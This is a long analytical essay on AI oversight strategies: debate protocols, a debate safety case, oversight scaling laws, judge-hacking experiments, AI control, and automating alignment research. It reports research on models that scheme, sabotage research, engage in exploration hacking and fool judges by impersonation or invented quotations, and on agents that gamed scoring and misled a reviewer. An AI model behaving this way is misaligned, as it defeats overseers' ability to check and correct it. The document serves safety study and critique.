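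Some honest arguments also fail under the protocol, which works only for stable arguments, where small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of being wrong. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, a single mistake is enough, so ρ is 50.

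When a prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even if the claim is true. Instability therefore makes the method less useful but not less safe. The original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves the guarantee for the same class of problems. In its protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, rather than on average, whatever the opponent does. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if its designers treat human judgement as a black box, assuming only that it returns answers. To extend debate to less stable arguments, researchers would have to make a more detailed closed assumption about how people judge.

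### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and covers a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company. Staff send a question to an offline data centre, the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and staff then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The safety case has four main claims.

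**The agent has learned to play the debate game well.** Developers can see when training has stopped producing improvements, but this doesn't show that the agent plays well, because it might be exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Developers might be able to look for exploration hacking by having a trusted model attempt the same task many times and estimating how much reward the agent should have been able to find. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out, and call this a major gap.

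**Playing well means giving correct answers, except in a small fraction of cases.** Developers can't check the answers directly, which is why they need debate. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, too large to run, that expands every argument and counterargument and has people judge every branch. Developers would have to show that debate gives nearly the same results as this process, and that the process finds the truth. Obfuscated arguments could make the first claim false. The second fails if some truths depend on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument, which seems likely for research taste. It also fails if judges make systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the agent will learn to exploit a consistent bias.

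**The error rate will not rise much during deployment.** In the sketch, the company handles distribution shift by continuing to train the agent, rather than by predicting which new situations it will meet. Debates assess every answer and action, and the company updates the model at regular intervals using the same rewards as before. This leaves open which shifts will occur, since the response doesn't depend on anyone having listed them. But it assumes that the judge will still be reliable in the new situations, and that the agent can't do much harm before the next update.

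**The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.** Buhl and colleagues suppose that successful sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, the company should expect about one bad action per run. That rate is acceptable if sabotage takes twenty bad actions, but not if it takes one. The same rate would also allow 100 bad actions over 100 runs, and a scheming agent could try to take them all in one run. This is why the sketch needs the resets, which make it harder for separate runs to coordinate. A version of the model also checks each finished paper in repeated debates, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

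The third and fourth claims hold only in a low-stakes setting, where the worst loss from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next update, is small compared with everything at stake. If a bad decision costs a company at most £1,000 and the company updates the model after every 200 decisions, it risks at most £200,000 between updates. No update schedule helps if one decision could release a pathogen or start a war, so the sketch excludes uses in which a few mistakes could be catastrophic. It also excludes questions that involve value judgements, and systems so much more capable than people that they might manipulate their own training. Buhl and colleagues admit that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet the low-stakes condition, but they hope that earlier systems, used carefully, could do some of the research needed for those later ones.

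*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for taking their name from safety engineering but not its practice of managing hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, because its argument depends on continued training after deployment. It does apply to the earlier stages, since the sketch starts from an existing model and includes little about design choices that would make the model easier to oversee.

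### Ten steps at 95%

The safety case covers a single system somewhat above human level. Many researchers hope to oversee stronger systems in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well this would work by having language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight.

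| Game | What the overseer has to do | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, find the one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading the arguments | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping its company in a simulation | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues gave each model two scores per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, using the Elo system from chess. An overseer with score G beats an opponent with score H with probability

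p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

They then fitted lines relating these scores to each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The table shows the success rates these lines predict when the final opponent is rated 400 points above the first overseer, with the best number of intermediate steps. In chess, a gap that size gives the weaker player about a 9% chance.

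The figure for debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. A more encouraging result is that more capable models made better judges, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, opponents gained more from added capability than overseers did, partly because more capable models were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked.

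If ten independent oversight steps each succeed 95% of the time, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With fourteen steps, the probability is below 50%. For a 95% chance that all ten succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Whether the 95% still applies at step ten matters more to this calculation than whether the steps are independent. If 95% is the chance that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, the answer is 60% with or without independence. But if the success rate starts at 95% and falls by one percentage point at each step, the chance of getting through all ten is only about 37%.

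Engels and colleagues measured single oversight steps between then-available models and told the opponents to be deceptive. Their predictions for longer chains extend the fitted lines and assume that neither side's ability levels off. This is a closed assumption about how oversight scales. Approximate continuity doesn't justify it, because a slightly more capable model may be the first to notice a weakness that all its overseers share. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that compound or reduce errors. Researchers can repeat the measurements with each new generation of models and see whether the lines bend, though only on tasks where they can determine which side was right.

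### Testing the judge in 2026

Until recently, most experiments tested whether reading a debate helps a judge, and few tested what happens when a model trains against that judge for a long time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as judge, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy was falling while its rewards rose.

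Adding a critic largely prevented this. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is probably more important than the higher accuracy, because developers could not tell when to stop training if they did not know the correct answers.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. With a limit but an even weaker judge, it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also finds that AI judges are easy to exploit, even with ordinary wrong solutions to school-level mathematics problems.

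The judge's habits also matter. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. A critic helped in three pairs, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairs is a small sample, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a debate.

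Results with human judges are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science, before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single AI didn't help. This is a real improvement, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Debate helped some AI judges and not others, which complicates plans to use models in place of people.

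Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, padding, fallacies or misleading first impressions. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average rhetorical trick is probably less effective. But training would similarly select for tricks that work, so this seems a fair test of what a judge would face.

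The questions in these experiments all have correct answers. Wanting a judge whose standards don't change makes sense for factual questions, but less sense for questions about what people should want. People may come to see those differently, partly because of what AI systems tell them, and continued training would then follow the judge's new views whether or not they were an improvement. Buhl and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out value judgements, but this also excludes many decisions people will want AI systems to help with.

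### Questions that don't break into parts

The other closed assumption, about the questions, has been tested less. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), work on scalable oversight generally assumes that a task belongs to a mathematical class whose answers a judge can certify through a series of claims and counterclaims. The paper argues that theorists should focus on what a model can learn from debate, because even if a judge can certify an answer, training may not produce a model that gives it.

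Barnes and Christiano also worried that debate, which is designed for explicit reasoning, might not work for things that people and models know from long experience of similar cases, as when a doctor recognises an illness at a glance. An expert with this kind of knowledge may be right to be 90% confident and still be unable to give an argument that a layperson could check.

Weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't need such an argument. Developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect judgements and hope that it learns what the supervisor was aiming at rather than copying the mistakes. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Collin Burns and others showing that weak supervision can bring out a stronger model's abilities. This approach doesn't require questions to break into checkable parts, but developers have to assume that the model will generalise as they intended on tasks that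 nobody can check.

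## AI control and the period it is meant to cover

AI control aims to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it doesn't generalise as its developers intended. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, sets out the strategy. Their main worry is scheming, in which a model secretly chooses actions that improve its chances of eventually seizing power.

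A developer can try to ensure that its models aren't scheming, or that a scheming model couldn't get past the safeguards. Redwood calls the first alignment and the second control, and Google DeepMind's plan has the same two lines of defence. Scheming leads to catastrophe only if both fail. If there is a 30% chance that a model is scheming, and a 10% chance that a scheming model would succeed, the risk from scheming is 3%.

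In Redwood's theory of change, developers build systems that are dangerous but very useful, and contain them with monitoring, restricted access and human review of suspicious actions. They then use the systems' work to make later AI safer and to gain time, for instance by helping governments assess risks and enforce rules. Eventually they need a more lasting solution, most obviously alignment methods that make containment unnecessary. Catching a model attempting sabotage also counts as success, because Redwood expects clear evidence of an attempt to make a shutdown much more likely.

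### A middle range of capability

The strategy depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three properties:

- **Very dangerous:** the system could cause an existential catastrophe if nobody took countermeasures.
- **Transformatively useful:** it could substantially reduce the risk from later AI, probably by speeding up research and development by a large factor, perhaps 30.
- **Uncontrollable:** it is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging tests of them, that containing it isn't feasible.

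Redwood expects AI systems to become useful and dangerous at about the same time, because planning, programming and awareness of their own situation make them both. It expects uncontrollable systems to come later, because they would probably need to be far better than any human team at hacking, persuasion or manipulating scientific results. Redwood thinks these skills will improve roughly in step with general ability unless developers specifically train for them, since language models' strengths on broad tasks had not looked wildly different from people's. It admits that this rests on few data points.

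AI control assumes that there is a range of capabilities in which models are useful enough but still controllable. This is a closed assumption, and it could easily be wrong. If a model became an excellent hacker while it was still a mediocre researcher, it would be uncontrollable before it was useful enough, and there would be no period for control to cover. A sudden jump across the whole range would have the same effect, so control also depends on capabilities improving roughly continuously.

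The value of control also depends on how models reason. In an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris said that control would be much less important if models could do their hardest thinking only in readable text, because people could check that text for plots. He expected fast AI progress to end that situation. But Redwood names long stretches of unreadable reasoning as one of the main things that could make useful systems uncontrollable. Control is therefore most valuable when models can hide some of their reasoning, but not long stretches of it.

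### What the AI system wants

Control leaves the AI system's values open. Developers don't have to know a model's goals, or predict what goals training will give it, because they assume the worst case. Redwood compares this to security at a large company, which can't be sure that none of its employees are spies and so designs its systems to withstand a few.

A red team (people playing the attacker) tests the safeguards by looking for the best attack the model could carry out and estimating how often it would work. This measures the model's capabilities, which are easier to establish than its motives, because a scheming model would behave well in any test of its motives that it recognised.

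Shlegeris guesses that fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so a second employee can usually check the first. Copies of one AI model can't check each other in the same way, because probably either all of them are scheming or none are. Developers therefore need another model they can trust, and Redwood proposes using weaker ones, such as GPT-4, that aren't capable enough to scheme. Redwood would be much more pessimistic if every model above the level of GPT-3 were secretly colluding. So control is open about the strongest model's goals, but it needs a closed assumption that the weaker models monitoring it can be trusted.

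Redwood also allows for attacks that red teams don't think of. If red-team tests indicate that the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model is below 1%, Redwood thinks the true figure is probably more like 5% to 20%. This allowance is unusually explicit, though its size is a judgement.

In April 2025, Anthropic described a related strategy in which developers audit a model repeatedly during training, then rewind and try again if they find signs of misalignment. This requires audits that can detect bad motives. Shlegeris does not object to varying the training and trying again, but he asks what a company would do if seven attempts in a row looked misaligned and its competitors were catching up. Control would at least let the company use the model it had.

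### How long the period might last

If companies develop AI as fast as they can, Redwood thinks the gap between the first useful, controllable systems and the first uncontrollable ones could easily be too short, perhaps six months or a year. It hopes that developers will hold off on building uncontrollable systems for several years. To show what they could do in that time, Redwood supposes that a company needs three months to set up its safeguards, that AI then makes research 30 times faster, and that making all earlier safety work obsolete would take 30 years at the normal pace. The company would then need 15 months, including the setup, to make that earlier work obsolete. The table applies the same figures to other periods.

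| Time before uncontrollable AI | Left after setup | Research done, in years at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 7.5 |
| 12 months | 9 months | 22.5 |
| 15 months | 12 months | 30 |
| 3 years | 33 months | 82.5 |

With six months, the company would finish only a quarter of the work. A system that sped up research 3,000 times would finish all of it in a few days, but setup would still take three months. Redwood concludes that developers gain fairly little by rushing to more powerful systems, which could be much more dangerous.

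Control also requires companies to commit resources. Redwood guessed in 2024 that it would take about 10% of a company's resources by the time AI had doubled the company's speed. A year later, Shlegeris was less hopeful that companies would commit that much. He told 80,000 Hours that he could list about 40 measures that would probably remove much of the problem, none of which seemed very hard. But he had drastically lowered his estimate of how many of them companies would have the time or appetite to adopt. He now often asks what ten concerned employees could achieve. They might, for example, run a small team that investigates suspicious actions by the company's AI agents.

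Shlegeris also expects that companies may keep using a model they think has more than a 5% chance of scheming, because their rivals won't stop. Control therefore depends on a fairly particular kind of developer, one that won't stop using a dangerous model but will put some resources into containing it.

### Plans A to D

In 2025 Greenblatt set out four plans for different amounts of political will. (These are unrelated to Plans A and B in the worked example near the beginning.) As *The current bottleneck is political will* summarises them, Plan D is for roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to implement safety measures. Plan A is for a world with a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt tentatively puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A.

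The middle of the scale is clearest in a 2026 roadmap by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, which they call a very rough draft. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Plan C assumes that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors and is willing to spend several months of that lead on safety. Plan B appears to assume more help from a national government, possibly including sabotage of rival projects.

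Under Plan C, the company keeps scaling up its models until they could take over the management of AI development if they were also aligned. It then pauses and uses most of its remaining lead to make the handover safe before going ahead with it. The roadmap includes reasons to depart from this plan. For example, a company with a large lead could pause earlier, and one with unusually good control methods might keep scaling for longer.

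Control might stop working before the models reach the planned pause, but Greenblatt and Larsen would probably still carry on, accepting some risk of losing control early to have more time for the handover later. That is a considerable retreat from Redwood's 2024 position that companies should keep every plausibly scheming model under control until they had an extremely solid argument that it was aligned. Greenblatt and Larsen also say that a misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. This is hard to reconcile with a risk of only 45% under the less careful Plan D, so the percentages are probably best read as a rough ranking.

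Greenblatt can write a plan for each level of political will without knowing which level will occur, although researchers need some idea of the odds to divide their time among the plans. Listing four levels is less restrictive than listing four kinds of danger would be, because political will comes in degrees and a level missing from the list will usually fall between two that are on it. All four plans still address one danger, takeover by misaligned AI.

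### Wentworth's case against control research

John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argues that the strategy is aimed at the wrong part of the problem. The argument has five main premises:

1. Control research deals only with deliberate deception by early transformative AI, and doesn't aim to work on anything more powerful.
2. Most of the existential risk comes from later systems, especially superintelligence, which will very probably kill or disempower everyone unless somebody first solves some hard technical problems.
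3. The most important job for early AI is therefore to help solve those problems.
4. It is most likely to fail at this by producing "slop", meaning research that looks sound and isn't.
5. Preventing scheming does little about slop.

It follows that control research can't reduce existential risk by much. Wentworth accepts that early AI might scheme successfully, and he finds many researchers' estimates of 2% to 20% sensible, but he thinks most of the danger is elsewhere.

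The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Wentworth imagines a company that asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence. The answer is flawed but looks fine, and nobody can test it on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The company's safety team has only worked on weaker systems, so it misses the flaw, and the company goes ahead. In one variation, the AI flatters the team by finding clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. In another, researchers ask the AI to criticise its own proposal and get a convincing defence with a fatal gap. In a third, they correctly establish that the AI isn't scheming and take this as a sign that its research is right.

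Wentworth argues that adding more generations of AI between the first useful systems and superintelligence doesn't help, because each generation has to get the next one to do good research as well as behave safely. He also doesn't expect much of what people learn from controlling early systems to apply to later ones. Suppose later systems think by producing something like the written record of a whole simulated society. Nobody could read it all, and some members of that society would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned.

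Wentworth leaves the kind of danger more open than control researchers do. Besides slop, he gives a lot of combined probability to strange failures that are each unlikely, and says it would be surprising if nothing weird happened. But the second premise is a strong closed assumption about when the danger comes, and anyone who thinks superintelligence will be easier to align has much less reason to accept the conclusion.

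### Replies from control researchers

Shlegeris replied that Wentworth had described control's main limitations reasonably well, but that they didn't justify giving control less than, say, 20% of safety research. He disputed the first premise, saying that control might also help with "moderately superintelligent" models and that it includes getting useful research out of systems that are trying to sabotage that research. He conceded that Redwood had mostly studied sudden catastrophes, such as escapes, because they were simpler. His definition of control excludes getting good research from a model that isn't scheming, so the fifth premise largely stands.

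In the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research*, one commenter used made-up numbers to illustrate the disagreement. In this example, early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence has a 99% chance. Spending a billion dollars on control reduces the first risk to 5%, while spending it on alignment reduces the second to 98%. The last row of the table adds a case that isn't in the comment.

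| Extra spending | Survive early AI | Survive superintelligence | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |
| Control, if it also protects alignment research | 95% | 2% | 1.90% |

The commenter concluded that alignment and control are both worth billions. But in the first three rows alignment adds 18 times as much as control, which supports Wentworth's priorities. The last row covers the case where early systems would otherwise have sabotaged the alignment research. Stopping them then also doubles the chance of surviving superintelligence, which puts control slightly ahead. Which row is closest to the truth depends mostly on how likely early AI is to scheme and, if it doesn't, on whether its research would be any good.

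Shlegeris suggested that the burden of proof was on people who would ignore scheming. That is a weak argument about how to divide a limited budget, because Wentworth claims that other problems are larger. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he expects scheming in early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, that Shlegeris expects the opposite, and that they had identified this disagreement but hadn't debated it.

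Other critics worried that companies would use controlled AI to build superintelligence faster. Greenblatt answered that making a scheming model work honestly speeds up capabilities research only to the extent that the model would otherwise have sabotaged it. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, thought scheming models would be more likely to hold back on safety research than on capabilities research, partly because capabilities progress is easier to measure and harder to fake. If so, control helps safety research more than capabilities research, but no one in the discussion had much evidence either way.

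The critics also wanted control researchers to say openly that their strategy needs a pause. Shlegeris answered that control had never claimed to be a complete plan, and that Redwood had already urged companies to hold off on wildly superintelligent AI while weaker systems could still solve the critical problems. Greenblatt has since co-written AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that Greenblatt and his co-authors give this plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

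## Handing alignment research to AI systems

AI control would give developers time to get useful work out of AI systems, and the work many of them most want is alignment research. As an argument, the plan to automate that research has five steps:

1. Working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult research, possibly in very little time.
2. Human researchers are too slow and too few to do it all.
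3. People can, however, align an AI system that is about as good at alignment research as the best human experts.
4. Many copies of that system can quickly work out how to align a more capable successor, and gather evidence that the method worked.
5. The successor does the same for the system after it, and people hand over more of the research each time.

OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in July 2023, when Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced its Superalignment programme. They gave themselves four years to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level and use it to help align superintelligence. OpenAI promised the programme 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team.

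The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) analyses the plan in detail in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* and, following Leike, calls the system in step 3 an "alignment MVP" (for minimum viable product). A developer that builds one can do at least as well as with human labour alone, and much faster. Step 2 could be wrong. In a talk on automating alignment, Carlsmith allowed that the problem might be easy enough to solve with a small amount of human work, but didn't want to rely on that. If people can neither do the work nor automate it, their main remaining option is to hold back the most capable systems.

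In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) writes that AI companies' main alignment strategy is now to use AI to speed up safety research. The companies also expect to automate AI research in general. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. If they are right, safety research at human speed would fall behind the rest of AI research.

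### What someone has to recognise

The plan leaves future problems and their solutions unusually open. Nobody has to predict today what difficulties a superintelligence will raise, because more capable researchers will work on them when they arise. But it makes a closed assumption that people, or AI systems they already trust, can tell good alignment research from bad. Developers need this ability to train the first automated researcher, since training rewards whatever the grader rates highly, and to decide whether to act on the results.

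How hard alignment research is to evaluate depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith calls tasks "number-go-up" when a score shows how well someone did, as in making a model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). Ordinary experimental science is harder to grade, but experiments can still prove a researcher wrong. Conceptual research is harder still, because other people can only judge the reasoning, for example when someone argues that a training method will keep working on systems far more capable than any in existence.

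Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), a list of open problems from its alignment team, compares the danger to a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to give answers that they know are flawed but that earn high marks. *R* is the reward that developers can measure, and *R\** is the reward they would give if they knew which answers were right. If a model understands human error well enough to predict *R* − *R\**, training on *R* may teach it to exploit the difference.

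Anthropic suggests work on several possible remedies. In recursive oversight, developers use AI assistants trained on *R* to build a better reward *R′*, then repeat this to get *R″*. One experiment tested weak-to-strong generalisation by training GPT-4 on GPT-2's judgements. In easy-to-hard generalisation, developers train only on problems that people can grade with confidence and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. Researchers can measure how well any of these remedies works only on questions where they have *R\** for comparison.

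### Ten failures with benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested handing alignment research to AI systems where the work is easiest to grade. They asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten familiar failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking, leaks of private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

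Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, choose a training method and describe it in a short paper. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The rules barred agents from using test data or copying a stronger model's answers.

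The score on each benchmark was the share of possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% had therefore closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which favours methods that help on all of them. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives a combined score of 43%, while closing half of each gives 50%.

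The agents' top method reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark they had never seen. Their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers who had published on these failures contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten. The best AI method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

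The comparison isn't equal, as Chen and colleagues point out. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but never saw how it performed, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of that figure is luck. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would score about 8 points too high. That is far less than the difference on deception, so most of the agents' advantage there probably came from trial and error. They would have this advantage in practice too, because an agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Starting the agents from the human ideas made no clear difference.

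The original blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the fixes made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost capability missed these drops because it could only detect ones larger than about 11 to 13 points.

The later title replaces "Reliably" with "Well-characterized", which makes the claim much narrower. Somebody had already noticed, defined and built tests for each of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues say that their agents would have nothing to work with if a failure were new, or had been too minor in weaker models for anyone to have written a benchmark. Failures that appear only after days of independent work would be much slower to study. The title also excludes hard-to-grade research, such as inventing better methods of oversight. The experiment therefore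 made a closed assumption about the kind of danger, which the plan as a whole leaves open.

One part of the study comes closer to step 4. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Training on only about 2,400 of these examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is good evidence that a model can help align a slightly stronger one. But the score covers the same ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment-related training.

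The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

### Choosing between research proposals

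*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge the quality of research proposals, a task with no objective score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. For each of the 92 remaining pairs, models had to say which proposal the researcher preferred.

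The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60% right, when guessing would get 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would get 77%. The margin of error for each model is about ten points, so the order of the models means little. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models put too much weight on how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to.

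The human results are also a problem for the plan, because agreement depended heavily on which judgements Baig and colleagues counted.

| Researchers' judgements of proposals that answer the same question | How often other researchers agreed |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

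So the 77% applies to pairs included in the benchmark because one researcher thought the answer was clear. On an ordinary pair, two researchers who hadn't discussed it agreed hardly more often than chance. Misreadings caused 17% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, and more care would fix those. But the largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so the figures may understate what careful judges could do. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which judgements were right.

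More capable models don't necessarily score better. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent, with very little wisdom, and very good at producing what an AI grader will like. An automated researcher with these traits would be hard to supervise.

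The research group Epoch AI has given models some of its own staff's work, including planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When people graded the work against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Scores may rise quickly, since the leading models were at 65% in October, when Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) published *We tried to automate Epoch*. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This last weakness matters most for the plan, because each generation of models would have to judge research done by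 very similar systems.

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight unpublished AI research problems and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but the benchmark doesn't test that skill.

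### Errors that pass to the next generation

Several members of the UK AI Security Institute's debate team think that handing alignment research to AI systems could fail even if no AI system is scheming. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that it could lead people to be convinced by a safety case for a dangerously misaligned system.

To decide whether the next system is safe, developers have to combine many research results into one assessment. These results aren't independent, because they rest on common assumptions and methods, the AI systems doing the research share weights and training data, and the people supervising them tend to have the same biases. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers who misjudge these connections can reach a badly mistaken assessment even if every piece of evidence is correct.

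Suppose three tests each miss a certain flaw 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss the flaw 0.1% of the time. If half of each test's misses come from a blind spot common to all three, they all miss it about 5% of the time, or fifty times as often. Running a thousand more tests with the same blind spot would barely help. If the developers go ahead, the next generation of AI researchers may inherit the blind spot from the research used to build it, and then check the following generation with the same blind spot.

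Some errors may be impossible to find from inside the process. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper gives the example of aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Engineers had plenty of evidence that the automation met its specification, but that was the wrong thing to check. Ideas such as mode confusion, in which the crew misunderstands what the autopilot is doing, had to come from outside researchers who studied pilots. One suggestion in the comments on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* is to state alignment goals in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Agents couldn't then cheat on the proof, but, as with the autopilot specifications, the goal itself could still be wrong.

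Carlsmith replies that developers could start by automating empirical work, where experiments provide feedback, and use it to test and improve ways of evaluating research, including scalable oversight and methods of detecting scheming. For instance, agents could plant errors in thousands of papers and measure how many of the errors a debate exposes. Developers would rely on AI systems for conceptual work only once they could judge it better. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that people's ability to judge research will stay at today's level. It is weaker against blind spots, because researchers can only plant kinds of error they have thought of.

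A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that empirical work can come so neatly before conceptual work, because ordinary science also needs conceptual judgement, which training on experimental results might not teach. But the commenter expects companies to train for that judgement, because commercially useful science requires it.

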